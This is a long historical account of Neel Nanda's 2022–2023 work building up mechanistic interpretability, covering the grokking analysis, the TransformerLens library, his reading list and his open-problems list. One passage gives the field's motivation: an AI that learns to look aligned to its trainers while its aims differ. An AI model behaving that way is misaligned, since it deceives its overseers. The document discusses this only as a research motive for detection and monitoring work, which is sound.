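# Neel Nanda's field-building for mechanistic interpretability, 2022–2023

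## Mechanistic interpretability in 2022 and Nanda's departure from Anthropic

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithms it has learned. Neel Nanda, a mathematician by training, worked in this field at the AI company Anthropic until mid-2022. After leaving, he put much of his effort into field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of a field's researchers. He wrote a software library, a reading list and a list of open problems, recorded himself reading papers, and mentored newcomers through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where he came to lead the mechanistic interpretability team.

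Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes down the algorithm that a neural network follows. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. When the trained network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the network can read all of them, but nobody knows what they mean, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in 2025. In early 2023, on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. This assumes there is something like source code to recover. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called this assumption a "bold hypothesis". He said that training doesn't reward a network for being readable, but that the algorithms that fit most naturally into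 its architecture may also make sense to people.

### How a transformer works

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the starting value of a running total for that position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

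The layers contain multilayer perceptrons and attention heads. Multilayer perceptrons process each position separately. They consist of neurons, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and, in the most common textbook version, output zero if the sum is negative. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, a head computes a query (the kind of information to look for), a key (the kind of information the position contains) and a value (the information to pass on). When a position's query closely matches an earlier position's key, the head copies the earlier position's value to the later one.

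A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. The best-known example involves the induction head, which Nanda explained on The Inside View using his own name. If a text contains "Neel Nanda" and later "Neel" again, "Nanda" is an excellent guess for the next token, though it would be a poor one if the text had never mentioned him. A single attention head cannot easily make this guess. It could match the second "Neel" to the first, but that would only retrieve "Neel". It needs to attend to the position after the first "Neel", but the key there is computed from the token "Nanda" alone and contains no information about the token before it.

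The network uses two heads in succession. A head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity one position forward, so the residual stream at "Nanda" also records that the previous token was "Neel". In a later layer, the induction head can build a key from that record. The query from the second "Neel" matches this key, and the head copies "Nanda" forward and raises its logit. The same mechanism works on random tokens that contain a repeated stretch, which rules out memorisation of common phrases as the explanation.

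Superposition makes most of a network harder to interpret. A network seems to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions, by letting them overlap. For example, two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can fit five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up about 0.31 of the value of each neighbouring feature, which is a tolerable error if few features are active at once. As a result, researchers find single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

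### A field of a few dozen people

Chris Olah, later Nanda's manager at Anthropic, had led the work that shaped the field. He and his collaborators had looked inside networks that classify images and found neurons that detected curves, and one that responded to many kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard neural networks described as inscrutable, and that these results made it seem plausible that people could fully understand them.

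By 2022 attention had moved to language models, and two papers from Anthropic shaped how researchers studied them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which Nanda co-wrote, worked out what algorithms could be expressed by transformers with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons, and introduced the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied the same heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This was evidence that findings from toy models could hold in large ones, which mattered to anyone without a large computing budget, but there was little other evidence. Asked on AXRP how far findings would carry over to larger models, Nanda said that he was confused about this too and that there was not much data.

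Mechanistic interpretability was a small field. In a 2023 conversation on The Inside View, the host remembered it having five people, and Nanda estimated that it now had "30 to 50"; both numbers were offhand. Outsiders also could not use the in-house software that Anthropic's team had for inspecting models, a gap that Nanda's TransformerLens library would soon help to fill.

### From Cambridge to Anthropic, and out

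Nanda finished an undergraduate degree in mathematics at Cambridge in 2020. He had come across the arguments about AI risk at about 14 and found them reasonable, but he told 80,000 Hours that he then did "absolutely nothing" about them for years. He interned in quantitative finance and had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He hesitated to go into safety research because he could not picture the job, and the mathematical work he had seen seemed useless to him. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with researchers whose work made sense to him, and he took a year to explore the field.

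Nanda did three internships that year: theory at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He did not enjoy any of them much, but he finished them convinced that the problem was real and that he could do something useful about it. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was, by his recollection, about the fourth member of the interpretability team. He nearly turned the offer down because he feared the work would be narrow and tedious.

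In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, Nanda writes that he worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, but he does not say why. The separation agreement required both sides to keep the circumstances confidential and not to disparage each other. Anthropic later released him from both clauses at his request, and he then wrote that he was "broadly a fan" of the company but had concerns about its part in the race to build more capable models. Nothing in this account suggests that his later field-building was a protest against Anthropic or that he left in order to pursue it. In *Interlude*, a blog note from that summer, he describes a few months of time off and "poking around" at independent research.

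Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, lists an undated $70,000 grant to support Nanda's independent research on interpretability. When AXRP released its interview with him in early 2023, he was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He joined as an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda ended up in the role "by accident", as he puts it.

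### The grokking result

Nanda's exploratory work produced a result within weeks or months. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a pattern they called grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic memorises its examples, fails at unseen ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an explanation, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022. Lieberum had reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer and noticed that its activations were strongly periodic, and Nanda worked out why. He was on holiday at the time and, in the post's words, "extremely nerd-sniped". He describes the post's arguments that the project is relevant to AI safety as after-the-fact reasoning. Nanda, Chan and colleagues published a fuller paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in January 2023.

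The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to do nearly as well on the rest.

The model had learned to add by, in effect, turning a dial. On a clock face, for example, which adds modulo 12, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees. A full turn of 360 degrees returns to the start, so the dial ends at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, with no separate step needed to find the remainder.

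The network has no dial, only numbers, and so it stores each turn as a cosine and a sine. To combine the turns *x* and *y* it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 9 and 5 on the clock, cos *x* = 0, sin *x* = −1, cos *y* = −0.87 and sin *y* = 0.5. This gives cos(*x* + *y*) = 0.5 and sin(*x* + *y*) = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network scores each candidate answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the combined turn. The candidate 2 scores cos 0 = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2, scores −1.

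With 113 positions on the dial, the runner-up would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network solves this by using five dials at once and adding up their scores. A step of one number turns the hands of these dials by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions respectively. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Most of these steps are easy for a transformer. It can store the sines and cosines in a lookup table and compute the final scores with a matrix multiplication. Multiplying cos *x* by cos *y* is harder because it needs a non-linear operation. The network does this partly through attention and partly through its neurons, which set negative sums to zero and so approximate multiplication well enough. Nanda and Lieberum call the second method very surprising.

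Because a plausible explanation of a network is easy to invent, Nanda and colleagues tested theirs. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons each approximately followed a simple formula in just one of the five frequencies. When they edited the network's output, removing any one of the five made its performance much worse. Removing everything except the five cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70 per cent, as one would expect if the rest was noise. Some details remain unexplained, including why the lookup table holds a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network do not use, which Nanda did not know.

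Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track it during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between then and about pass 9,400, the rotation circuit grew, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, up to pass 14,000, after weight decay (a standard training pressure towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers. Most of the learning had therefore happened before the sudden change, and the usual measurements had not shown it. However, the method could not have predicted when the jump would come, and the researchers built its two main measures from the solution to this one task, after much manual work.

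Nanda told The Inside View that this was probably when he was most clearly sure he wanted to go on. At Anthropic he had contributed to other people's projects, and he could always tell himself that he had merely helped. This time he had believed that grokking was an obvious target for these methods when nobody else was acting on that idea, and he had been right. He called it "my research thing that I owned." The thread announcing the work was his first tweet and, at the time of the interview, still his most popular. In a later self-review under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he counts the work as "a major win" for field-building, though he grants that this is hard to measure, and he guesses that going viral helped more than publication at a conference. He also thinks people overrate the result. He values it as proof that someone can recover an unexpected algorithm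 from a trained network, and is much less interested in the trigonometry itself.

### Why others should join

Nanda's main argument for mechanistic interpretability concerned deception. A highly capable AI system might behave well because its aims are good, or because it has learned to look good to the people training it, and they may not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone. On the AXRP podcast, he described a sliding scale of success, without promising any of it. A check for such problems that took a large team two years per system would be reasonably useful. One that took a day would be more useful, and an automatic one that other safety researchers could run on their own methods would be better still. He also worked on it because he found it fun and "scientifically fascinating", a reason he said carried quite a lot of weight with him.

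In the same interview, Nanda discussed the best objection to recruiting anyone, which is that understanding networks could help people build more powerful ones. He called this by far his strongest guess at how his work might do harm. As a possible example, he cited a recent paper proposing a rival to the transformer. As he recalled, it had compared its design with induction heads, and he thought they might have inspired it. His rule of thumb was to worry most about publishing findings tied to the largest models and less about circuits in small ones. Beyond that, he relied on a hunch that a world with some insight into these systems is safer than one without. This is a thin defence of an effort to enlarge a whole field, and he said he had no confident answer.

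In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the ambition of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system was not deceptive. He still thought the field was worth investing in for more modest uses, such as monitoring.

Nanda also argued that the field was neglected. He said on The Inside View that so few people had tried interpretability that it would be embarrassing to suffer a catastrophe that looking inside the model could have prevented. The shortage of researchers also gave newcomers an opportunity. When Nanda looked at the field, he thought he could be among its top researchers within a year. He was a gifted mathematician taught by Olah, and most of his readers had neither advantage. But it was easy to get started, since the grokking network was tiny and its analysis ran in a notebook in a web browser. Nanda and Lieberum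 ended their post with follow-up questions, a notice that Nanda was looking for a research assistant, and a first exercise for beginners, which was to train a transformer on modular subtraction, work out what algorithm it ought to use, and check whether it does.

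## The software library, reading list and video walkthroughs of autumn 2022

After he left Anthropic, Nanda missed its software. Libraries such as HuggingFace and DeepSpeed made it easy to run or train a model, but researchers who wanted to read and change a model's activations had to write most of the code themselves. Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library in response, and recalls in its README that he was "extremely frustrated" by this. He first named it EasyTransformer and had renamed it by January 2023.

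Nanda took much of the library's interface from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built for Anthropic's own researchers. His main aim was to keep the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research would "feel like play". Many experiments on small models run in seconds, so writing the code accounts for a large part of the time they take.

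### Loading, caching and hooks

Nanda explains the library in a tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The user first loads a model by giving its name, and the library fits the model's weights into its own transformer code. Early versions offered more than 40 models. The tutorial uses GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Nanda also trained 12 tiny models for the library, with one to four layers each, because he expected them to be easier to interpret and to contain circuits that also appear in larger models.

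The second step is to run the model on some text and save its activations. An ordinary run returns only the logits, but TransformerLens can also return a cache, a dictionary of all the activations filed by name and layer. For a sentence of 33 tokens, the first layer's attention entry holds 12 grids, one for each head. Each 33-by-33 grid shows how much each position attends to every other.

The third step is to intervene with hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one activation. When the run reaches that activation, the library passes its current value to the function, and the rest of the model runs on whatever value the function returns. A function that returns nothing only reads the activation and leaves the run unchanged. In one example, Nanda uses a hook to set a first-layer head's values to zero. The model's loss on the sentence rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so the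 head was slightly improving the model's predictions. He also warns that hooks stay attached until something removes them, so an experiment that crashes halfway can leave the model altered for the next one.

### Finding an induction head

Nanda uses a simple test to find induction heads. He generates 50 random tokens and repeats them once. The model cannot predict the first half, but it can predict the second half by looking back at the first. At position 60, for example, the token is the same as at position 10, so the model should predict the token at position 11, which is 49 places back. This distance is the same throughout the second half.

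Nanda attaches a hook to the attention patterns of all 144 heads and averages how much attention each one gives to the token 49 places back. A head that attended only to that token would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it would score between 0.01 and 0.02. Head 5 in layer 5 (the sixth head of the sixth layer, since numbering in the library starts at zero) scores extremely high. To repeat the test on DistilGPT-2, a version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, he changes the model name in the code and runs it again.

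### Activation patching

The induction score measures where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. Activation patching can test this by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Nanda demonstrates it on a task from a paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The "clean" prompt mentions that John and Mary visited a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". In the "corrupted" prompt, John gives the milk, so the answer becomes "Mary". Only one name differs between the prompts, so the rest of what the model works out, such as that a name should come next, is much the same in both runs.

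The measure of success is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". GPT-2 Small gets 4.3 on the clean prompt and −2.7 on the corrupted one, so it solves both. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but copies in one activation from the clean run, and calculates how much of the difference this restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the patched run gives 2.2. The result is (2.2 + 2.7) / (4.3 + 2.7) = 0.7, so this single activation restores 70 per cent of the difference. A result of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and a result of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean answer. GPT-2 Small is also biased towards "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits whatever the prompt, but this adds the same amount to all three numbers, so the subtractions cancel it out.

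Nanda patches the residual stream at each layer and position in turn, which takes about 200 runs. In the early layers, only the position of the second "Mary" matters, because the prompts differ there. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last position, where the model uses it to choose a name. The experiment shows where the information is and when it moves, but not yet how the heads compute the answer.

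Stefan Heimersheim, who posts as StefanHex, showed how to narrow the search further in a tutorial he wrote as a SERI MATS scholar in the winter of 2022. He told readers they could get up to speed on practical research in one weekend. His prompt introduces a woman named Alex Hart and later repeats "Alex", so the model should predict "Hart". He first swapped in the surname "Carroll" and patched whole positions to see where the model moved the surname. In GPT-2 the movement was spread over several layers, so he switched to one of Nanda's two-layer models, where it happened in one. He then patched single heads and looked at the attention patterns of those that mattered. One head attended to the previous token and another to the surname. These are the two halves of an induction circuit. He was "pretty certain" of this, but suspected that the model also had a second version of the circuit, which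 he had not yet tested.

### The library after Nanda

Nanda handed over the maintenance of TransformerLens to Joseph Bloom, who then asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over in April 2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports merging about 30 contributions from around 20 people in his first month. When he asked users about their problems, one of the most common complaints was that the library did not support the model they wanted.

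This problem came from Nanda's original design, which used one transformer implementation to cover many slightly different models so that the same analysis code would work on all of them. Someone had to reimplement each new model design inside the library, and any mismatch with the original could introduce errors. The code was also hard to read, and Nanda wrote a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2 for learners. Early versions of the library also could not split a model across several graphics processors, which made models above about 7 billion parameters impractical.

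Meyer designed a replacement that keeps each model's original HuggingFace code and wraps it in a common interface. In 2025 he sought money for the work through *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, an appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for two months of work and noted that he had not been involved in the library for a while. Another commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. This suggests wide use, though it is unclear how many of those projects would have gone ahead with other tools.

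Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and released the new version on 17 April. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that it supports 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. Caches and hooks work as before. Nanda's original loader still runs, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

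### The reading list of October 2022

To help newcomers decide what to read, Nanda published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* on 18 October 2022. It has four sections in order of priority: what the field is, its key concepts, further reading and a "bonus" section. For many papers, Nanda explains which parts to read closely, which to skim and which to skip. Papers rarely include such advice themselves, since their authors have reason to present every part as worth reading.

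The top section at first held two works. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, proposed that networks contain understandable circuits. Nanda recommends reading all of it, but to grasp a way of thinking rather than to be persuaded, and suggests asking what one would expect to see if its claims were false. He co-wrote the other work, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. He advises readers to study its account of the residual stream and attention heads closely and to skip the eigenvalues, which offer "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper".

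He was just as blunt about *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, another paper he had worked on, which in his view "goes way overboard on rigour". He thought one of its striking results, that induction heads form at about the same time in all models, was somewhat overblown. His own preliminary experiments suggested the timing depended on training settings.

Another entry, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studies an earlier Google language model. The paper examines the texts that most activated a neuron that seemed easy to interpret. These texts had a clear pattern within one dataset, but the pattern changed when the dataset did. The same caution applies to Neuroscope, a website Nanda built that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in a selection of models.

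### The dispute over academic interpretability

In the bonus section, Nanda wrote that he was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability research and rarely found its insights useful in his work. He still suggested skimming a survey of it, partly to check whether he was being arrogant.

A reader asked in the comments why AI safety researchers dismissed academics' work, since explaining neural networks in terms that people can understand seemed like just what academics would want to do. Nanda replied that he was fairly confused about this too. He said that he had not read widely, that the academic work might be great, and that he might just be a chauvinist. A second reader pointed out that the survey he had filed under "the rest of interpretability" was about the inner structure of networks, which sounded like mechanistic interpretability. Nanda admitted that he had only vaguely skimmed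 it. His verdict is therefore weak evidence of the literature's quality, though it is decent evidence of what he had found useful.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the consequences of this neglect of earlier research. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016. Olah's approach was new when he applied it to image models, but when his followers turned to language, few of them knew that their goals and methods continued existing work. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums and chat servers that the older community did not read. Academics complained of rediscoveries, and one joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing is the established method of training a small classifier on a model's activations to see what information they contain.

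Saphra and Wiegreffe direct some of this criticism at Nanda's explainer and glossary, a long 2022 document that collects the field's scattered jargon. In it, he distinguished mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability work by its culture and "research taste" rather than by a strict technical definition. He also credited activation patching to a 2022 paper known as ROME, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The TransformerLens tutorial gives the same credit, so newcomers who relied on Nanda's materials would have learned the method well but been misinformed about its history. He later added an entry on causal mediation analysis, another name for activation patching, to the lowest section of the reading list. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute interpretability's popularity to the newer community.

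### The 2024 replacement

Nanda replaced the list in 2024 with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. He says there that he deliberately does not always cite the first paper on an idea, because the list is for people with limited time who want to reach current research quickly. This approach is reasonable for choosing a first project, but it does not solve the problem of researchers rediscovering earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the new list as one of several guides whose accounts of language models start in 2021 or 2022.

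Two years later, the new list had a long section on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many rarely active features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. All the papers in that section were less than a year old. Nanda moved both the induction heads paper and his own grokking paper to the bonus section, commenting that nothing important had properly built on either.

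His opinion of the ROME paper changed too. In 2022 he had called it "a strong contender for my favourite non Chris Olah interpretability paper", mainly for its use of activation patching. The paper also edited facts in a model, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later researchers found that the layers that mattered most under patching were not the easiest to edit, and that an edited model could give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace if the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Nanda now saw little reason to study the editing method closely, except as an exercise in spotting the flaw. He gave such exchanges between papers their own section because he thinks reading them is good training for a researcher.

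In a later comment under the new list, Nanda estimates that he spent five to ten hours writing it. He says that after a year and a half it badly needs an update, but that even a year of use would have justified the effort. He thinks many newcomers have found it useful, though he gives no figures.

### The video walkthroughs

Nanda had already posted mathematics classes on YouTube as a student. He told The Inside View that he got the idea of recording himself reading a paper from Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI interpretability researcher who had done so with an interactive article. One evening, in a call booth at a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, Nanda talked through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he thought most people did not understand. He spoke into his laptop's microphone and drew diagrams on its trackpad for three hours, finishing at 3 a.m.

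Nanda recalls the recording having about 5,000 views. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, shared it. Several people told Nanda that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard the walkthrough. These are his own anecdotes, but they are plausible, because a paper has to be concise and states each idea once, while someone talking through it can repeat a point, redraw a diagram and mention which parts confuse people. Nanda recommends reading the paper before watching the walkthrough.

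Nanda's later walkthroughs were more often conversations, because he would put off recording a monologue but would turn up if he had arranged to read a paper with someone. He and Lawrence Chan, his co-author on the grokking paper, discussed why a very low loss is hard to measure, among other things. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a gap smaller than about 0.0000001 next to the number 1, so rounding errors can distort the results. Viewers could learn from these conversations about practical obstacles that get little space in a finished paper.

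Nanda also made a two-part tutorial on writing GPT-2 from scratch. He thinks readers need a detailed understanding of transformers to get the most out of *A Mathematical Framework*, and recommends that they learn to code a basic transformer themselves.

Other recordings show him doing research. In one, he uses TransformerLens to investigate whether a tiny model can derive each token's position without being given it, and he published the code alongside the video. Such recordings show how a researcher chooses the next experiment before knowing the answer, while papers usually present the argument in its final order. On The Inside View, Nanda described three ways he works: trying to confirm a guess, trying to break one that seems to be going too well, and, when he is too confused to have a guess, plotting things and following his curiosity. He said the last had been the most productive.

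## The list of 200 open problems, December 2022, and how it aged

Newcomers who had learned TransformerLens and read the recommended papers still needed a research question. In December 2022 Nanda began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence with an introduction and nine posts on separate areas. He believed such a young field was full of easy discoveries and wanted to support this with specific examples. The sequence has more than 200 problems. *Card View for COP*, a later online index of the "concrete open problems", has 339 entries, though some are parts of a larger question and Nanda added a few afterwards.

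In each of the nine posts, Nanda explained why the area interested him, gave practical tips, linked to resources and then listed the problems. He starred the ones he found exciting and graded every problem by difficulty. Grade A problems would take a few days to two weeks for a beginner who had learned the basics. Grade B problems would take at least several weeks. Grade C problems could fill an internship of two or three months, and he advised beginners against them. Grade D problems were ambitious but vague, so much of the work would be deciding what to do. He called these time estimates very rough guesses.

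| Area | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Toy language models | How does a single neuron in a one-layer model work? |
| Circuits in real language models | How does a model turn "Ringmaster Friendship Union" into "RFU"? |
| Algorithmic problems | How does a small transformer add five-digit numbers? |
| Superposition | Does information about a token's position get dimensions of its own? |
| Training dynamics | Why does a model learn each digit of a sum in a separate jump? |
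| Techniques, tooling and automation | When does deleting a component give misleading results? |
| Image models | Do later layers contain families of neurons, like the early ones for curves at different angles? |
| Reinforcement learning | Why does a small trained agent cut down trees too fast in a new environment? |
| Learned features in language models | Which complex concepts do neurons in the middle layers represent? |

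Five-digit addition, a grade B problem, is harder than it looks because a model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose the first digit before the others. The sum of 44,444 and 55,555 is 99,999, but adding 1 to either number makes it 100,000, so one units digit can change the whole answer. Nanda suggested also trying the digits in reverse order, since each digit would then need only a carry from the one before. He had noticed that a model learning this task improves suddenly once for each digit of the answer, six times in total. Two further problems on the list were to explain why this happens and what determines the order.

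### Starting on a real problem early

Alongside the sequence, Nanda published a guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. He advised learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, not just reading papers. He also told them when to move on, for example once they understood 80 per cent of the solutions in Callum McDougall's TransformerLens tutorials.

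After learning the basics, a learner could replicate and extend a paper, take a problem from the sequence, or survey the literature while coding. Nanda recommended the first as the default and warned that starting with an open problem was harder. He advised those who did so to choose a problem graded A or B, and suggested they could try five favourites for a day or two each before settling on one. He considered a failed project a success if it taught useful skills. The most common mistake he saw among junior researchers was devising an elaborate explanation of a model's behaviour and missing a simple one. He urged them to look for evidence against their own ideas, for instance by making many small changes to the prompt.

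Nanda condensed this advice into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, a weekend plan for a hackathon run by Apart Research. Participants were to watch an hour-long video on transformers, copy code from the TransformerLens demo into a free online notebook and pick a problem. Those who wanted to avoid coding could read the texts that most activated a neuron, guess what it detected and test the guess by typing in new text. Algorithmic tasks offered the best chance of a complete answer. People who chose toy language models might make some progress but should not expect to finish anything.

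In 2023 Nanda also gave a talk to members of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. He called the talk "in part an ad" for the sequence and paired his examples of research with problems the audience could try. He thought some of his listeners were prone to search for the single most important question and never start, so he told them to pick one that seemed fun.

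People working alone from the same list could easily duplicate each other's work. In March 2023 Jay Bailey put the problems into a shared spreadsheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. One column links to finished work and another lists people who are working on a problem or want to. Bailey asked them to add the date so that others could tell a recent sign-up from an old one. A contributor called Kunvar then made a searchable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with a column where people could ask for collaborators or mentors.

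### What happened to the problems

The spreadsheet gives a rough idea of which problems people worked on. About a third of the 33 algorithmic entries link to finished or partial work, compared with six of the 38 entries on circuits in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. These figures depend on volunteers adding links, so they miss some work. They may also include work that the list didn't prompt, since someone may have linked an existing paper that answered the question.

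It is unclear where the idea for the work on five-digit addition came from. Contributors to the spreadsheet linked a write-up that Philip Quirke published in October 2023, commenting that transformer addition "is now explained", and added two posts on how a small transformer subtracts two-digit numbers. Another problem was how models continue sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday". One contributor worked on it at a hackathon and found components that several such tasks shared, including an attention head that produced the next member of a sequence, but called the work "rushed and crude". The spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 Small handles time and to a December 2023 paper on heads of this kind, but only as "related work".

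The problem of backup heads came from the paper on predicting "John" after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The researchers had identified "name mover" heads, which raise the score of the right name. When they deleted an important one, later heads changed their behaviour to compensate. If the deleted head had contributed 3 points to the right answer's score and the later heads now contribute 2 more than before, the score falls by only 1, and a researcher who looks only at the total will underestimate the deleted head. Nanda asked whether other heads in the circuit had backups (grade A) and whether there was a general pattern (grade B).

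Nanda still did not know the mechanism when he gave his 2023 talk. He noted that some of the compensation came from heads that had been suppressing the right answer and now suppressed it less. Later research on copy suppression, by people he mentored, explained part of the effect. Contributors also linked a document on the grade A question, and one person signed up for the other question in July 2023.

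The clearest connection between the list and a result involves Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its creators had recovered the state of the board from its activations, using small neural networks as probes. Nanda listed the model as a grade C problem and suggested starting with a simpler probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations. He then worked on the model himself and found that it does represent the board in this linear way, although its only input is moves. He added several follow-up problems to the list. Because Nanda made this progress on a problem he had set himself, it is not evidence that the list worked for newcomers. The spreadsheet's entry for the original problem is still blank, so the spreadsheet is an incomplete record of progress on the list.

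### The cost of choosing easy problems

Nanda chose problems on which newcomers could make progress quickly, and acknowledged that he had left out many important directions because they were less concrete. This made sense because choosing a research question takes judgement that beginners have not had time to develop, and a list lets them practise experiments first. Algorithmic tasks also make it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because they know exactly what the right answers are and can train a model small enough to study in full.

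Small results could also be useful to the field. In *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation*, Nanda wrote that researchers understood only about three circuits in real language models well. He thought it might be best not to focus too hard on automating circuit discovery until they had at least 20 varied examples, because automated methods need to be tested on known circuits. In his 2023 talk, he put the number of well-understood circuits at about five.

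The easier problems were often not the more important ones. The algorithmic category has the highest share of recorded work of the three, and most of its seven beginner problems have links. But Nanda wrote in that post that he was less excited about algorithmic problems than about some other areas, and valued them largely as practice. He guessed that the trigonometry from his grokking work would not carry over to other tasks. The list was therefore better suited to training people than to directing the field's effort. He had accepted this limitation, since he presented the list mainly as a place for newcomers to start.

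### Out of date by July 2024

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction. He called the sequence "fairly out of date" and no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example, he noted that it lacked sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the areas that interested him most.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It takes a vector of activations *x*, turns it into a much longer vector *f* in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Each entry of *f* should then correspond to one feature. In the basic version, training minimises

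‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, whose values are never negative, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Nanda's list included the right question about superposition but not sparse autoencoders as a tool. One of its 45 entries on superposition, a grade C problem, was to train a language model with far wider layers than usual and see whether superposition went away. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original model unchanged and puts the extra width in a separate network.

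In mid-2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a replacement list drawn from its interpretability team's unused project ideas. The team called Nanda's list very useful to people entering the field, but wrote that many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier. The first and longest group of projects on Apollo's list was about sparse autoencoders and related methods. One of the other projects was to measure how much of a tiny language model researchers understood, by writing ordinary code for every rule they could find in it and comparing the code's predictions with the model's.

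*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was a broader successor to the list. Its 29 authors came from companies, non-profit organisations and universities, and included Nanda as well as Joseph Bloom and Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on TransformerLens and its tutorials. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review in September 2025. Some newcomers kept using the old list, and people were still signing up for problems in the spreadsheet in spring 2025.

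Sparse autoencoders soon disappointed Nanda too. Nanda (2025) recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve measures such as how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and he does not think he learned much. The team then tested them on practical tasks and found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

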